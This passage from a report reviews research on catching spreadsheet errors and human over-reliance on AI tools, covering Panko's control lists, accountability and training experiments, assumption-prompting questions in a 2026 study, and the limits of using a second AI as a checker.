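- version numbers, passwords and locked formulas
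- reconciliation of the data that goes in
- inspection of the logic by someone other than the developer

Panko and Ordway thought the list valuable but objected to some of its priorities. It listed complexity first among the risk factors and size further down, although the number of errors depends mostly on the number of formulas. It also seemed to accept having only one inspector. Panko and Ordway had no data on whether these controls reduced errors.

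Firms did not always test spreadsheets thoroughly, even when the law gave them a reason to. In Panko's 2005 webcast, 73% of respondents said their firms tested only some of the cells when testing important financial spreadsheets, and only 2% said their firms had several people test every cell. Employees can also get around controls. The Australian company Rabbit Photo locked its formula cells to stop people typing over them, but employees turned the protection off.

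Locks, passwords and version numbers protect a correct spreadsheet from later damage, but they don't help anyone find a formula that was wrong from the start, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

### Accountability, training and practice with failures

An employee who would lose more if an error got out has more reason to check for it. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less prone to automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable, they found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more, but they may have been more careful people.

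*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. Accountability may therefore help people cope with a poor tool, but both aids were far less reliable than one that is wrong one time in fifty.

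A firm can easily introduce accountability by asking a named person to sign off each workbook. But signing off won't help that person catch errors if they have no time to check or don't know what to look for.

In Skitka's follow-up experiment, training that explained how people come to rely too much on automated aids reduced commission errors but not missed-alert errors. This training takes little effort to give, but the researchers tested people straight afterwards, so its effect may wear off.

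Practice with failures seems to help people catch mainly the kinds of failure they have already seen, as it did for Bahner's engineering students. Practice for analysts should therefore include wrong growth rates and invented figures as well as broken totals.

Firms could also plant errors in ordinary workbooks and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. That would provide the feedback that Panko found lacking in spreadsheet work, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Improvement is likely to be slow, since software companies have typically needed two years or more to become good at inspection.

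### Questions that interrupt the user

A "cognitive forcing function" is an interruption that makes people think before they can continue. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such interruptions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating. Their own experiment, published in January 2026, tested interruptions in AI-assisted writing.

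The 214 participants, from Britain and the United States, each did five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task they saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants judged whether the work was ready to use, answered questions about the plan if their group was given any, judged the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the error, or correctly found nothing wrong.

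One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

People who had to identify assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who got the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed detectably from the group with no questions. The experiment is reasonable evidence that asking people to identify assumptions works better than asking the "what if" question, but weak evidence that asking either is better than asking nothing.

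An appendix makes the result harder to interpret. It uses a statistical model to estimate how often each group judged the work correctly, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks:

| Questions | Participants | Estimated correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 42% |
| None | 60 | 52% |
| What if | 50 | 58% |

This is the reverse of the order in the unadjusted results, where the assumptions group was the most accurate. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent and don't explain the reversal. The simplest explanation is that the model counted wrong judgements as right ones. That would also explain why it makes people look more accurate on the tasks with errors, when the unadjusted results show they were less accurate. If so, the assumptions group was right 67% of the time and the group with no questions 48%, which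 would be a substantial benefit. Someone would have to check the data to be sure.

The assumptions question did not detectably increase the effort the tasks took. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but the combination had no detectable effect on over-reliance, so staff preferences are not a reliable basis for choosing between such tools. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often prompted participants to go back to source material they had skipped. One participant realised that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the materials.

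In the furniture forecast, an analyst who asks what the tool has assumed about unit sales might discover that the sales figures already include growth. But the experiment used writing tasks, and the researchers warn that people may make and look for errors differently in spreadsheets.

### Explanations and source links

Ghosh and colleagues also cite research in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, or made it worse, because people took an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. But in the maze experiments, an explanation that made errors quicker to find reduced over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were hard.

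Links from a forecast to the cells behind it make the forecast easier to check, but reviewers can ignore them. The links also don't expose omissions, such as a missing line for returns, because there is no cell to link to.

### A second AI as the checker

Automatic checking takes little effort, but older programs for auditing spreadsheets were poor at finding errors. Panko reports that those in Anderson's experiment caught only 27% of the seeded errors. Thorne's AI models found 67% on average, but in a small spreadsheet with fairly obvious errors.

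A reviewer who finds 60% of errors and an AI checker that finds 67% would together find 87% if they missed errors independently. They would find fewer if the same errors were hard for both, as with Panko's three inspectors. The overlap in missed errors could be even greater if one AI model checks another's work, since different models sometimes make the same mistake.

People may also check less once an AI tool has found no errors in a workbook. If the AI finds only 30% of the errors, a reviewer who would have found 60% alone must still find at least 43%, or the two checks together will catch fewer errors than the reviewer would have alone. It would probably be safer for the reviewer to list errors before seeing the AI's list, then combine the two, as Panko's groups did.

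False alarms can also add errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* describes an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than those who didn't, because they often accepted its wrong suggestions. An AI checker that rewrites formulas could likewise add errors to a workbook. It is safer to have the checker list suspected errors and let a person decide what to change.

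### What official guidance asks for

The experiments support using separate checkers better than they support telling people to verify, which had no detectable effect in Skitka's experiment. But the best results came from three inspectors, and the guidance requires only one. The experiments tested the general ideas behind the advice, not the rules themselves, and none involved accountants reviewing AI-built workbooks.

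### Old errors and new ones

Separate inspectors should help with both hand-built and AI-generated workbooks, since a total that omits the last row looks the same whoever wrote it. Reconciling results with an independent figure also works for both, as does rerunning old inputs after a change. Accountability could apply to both, although the experiments tested it only with automated aids.

Building spreadsheets in groups mainly helps prevent the errors people make when they write formulas themselves. If a tool writes the formulas, the group can still decide what the model should contain, but working together no longer prevents those formula errors. Waiting two weeks before rereading also works best when people check their own work.

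Training about over-reliance is specific to automation, and so are links from an answer to its sources. Looking up every reference mainly helps catch sources that an AI tool has invented. Asking what a model assumes would be just as sensible for a forecast that a colleague built by hand, although Ghosh and colleagues tested it only on AI plans.
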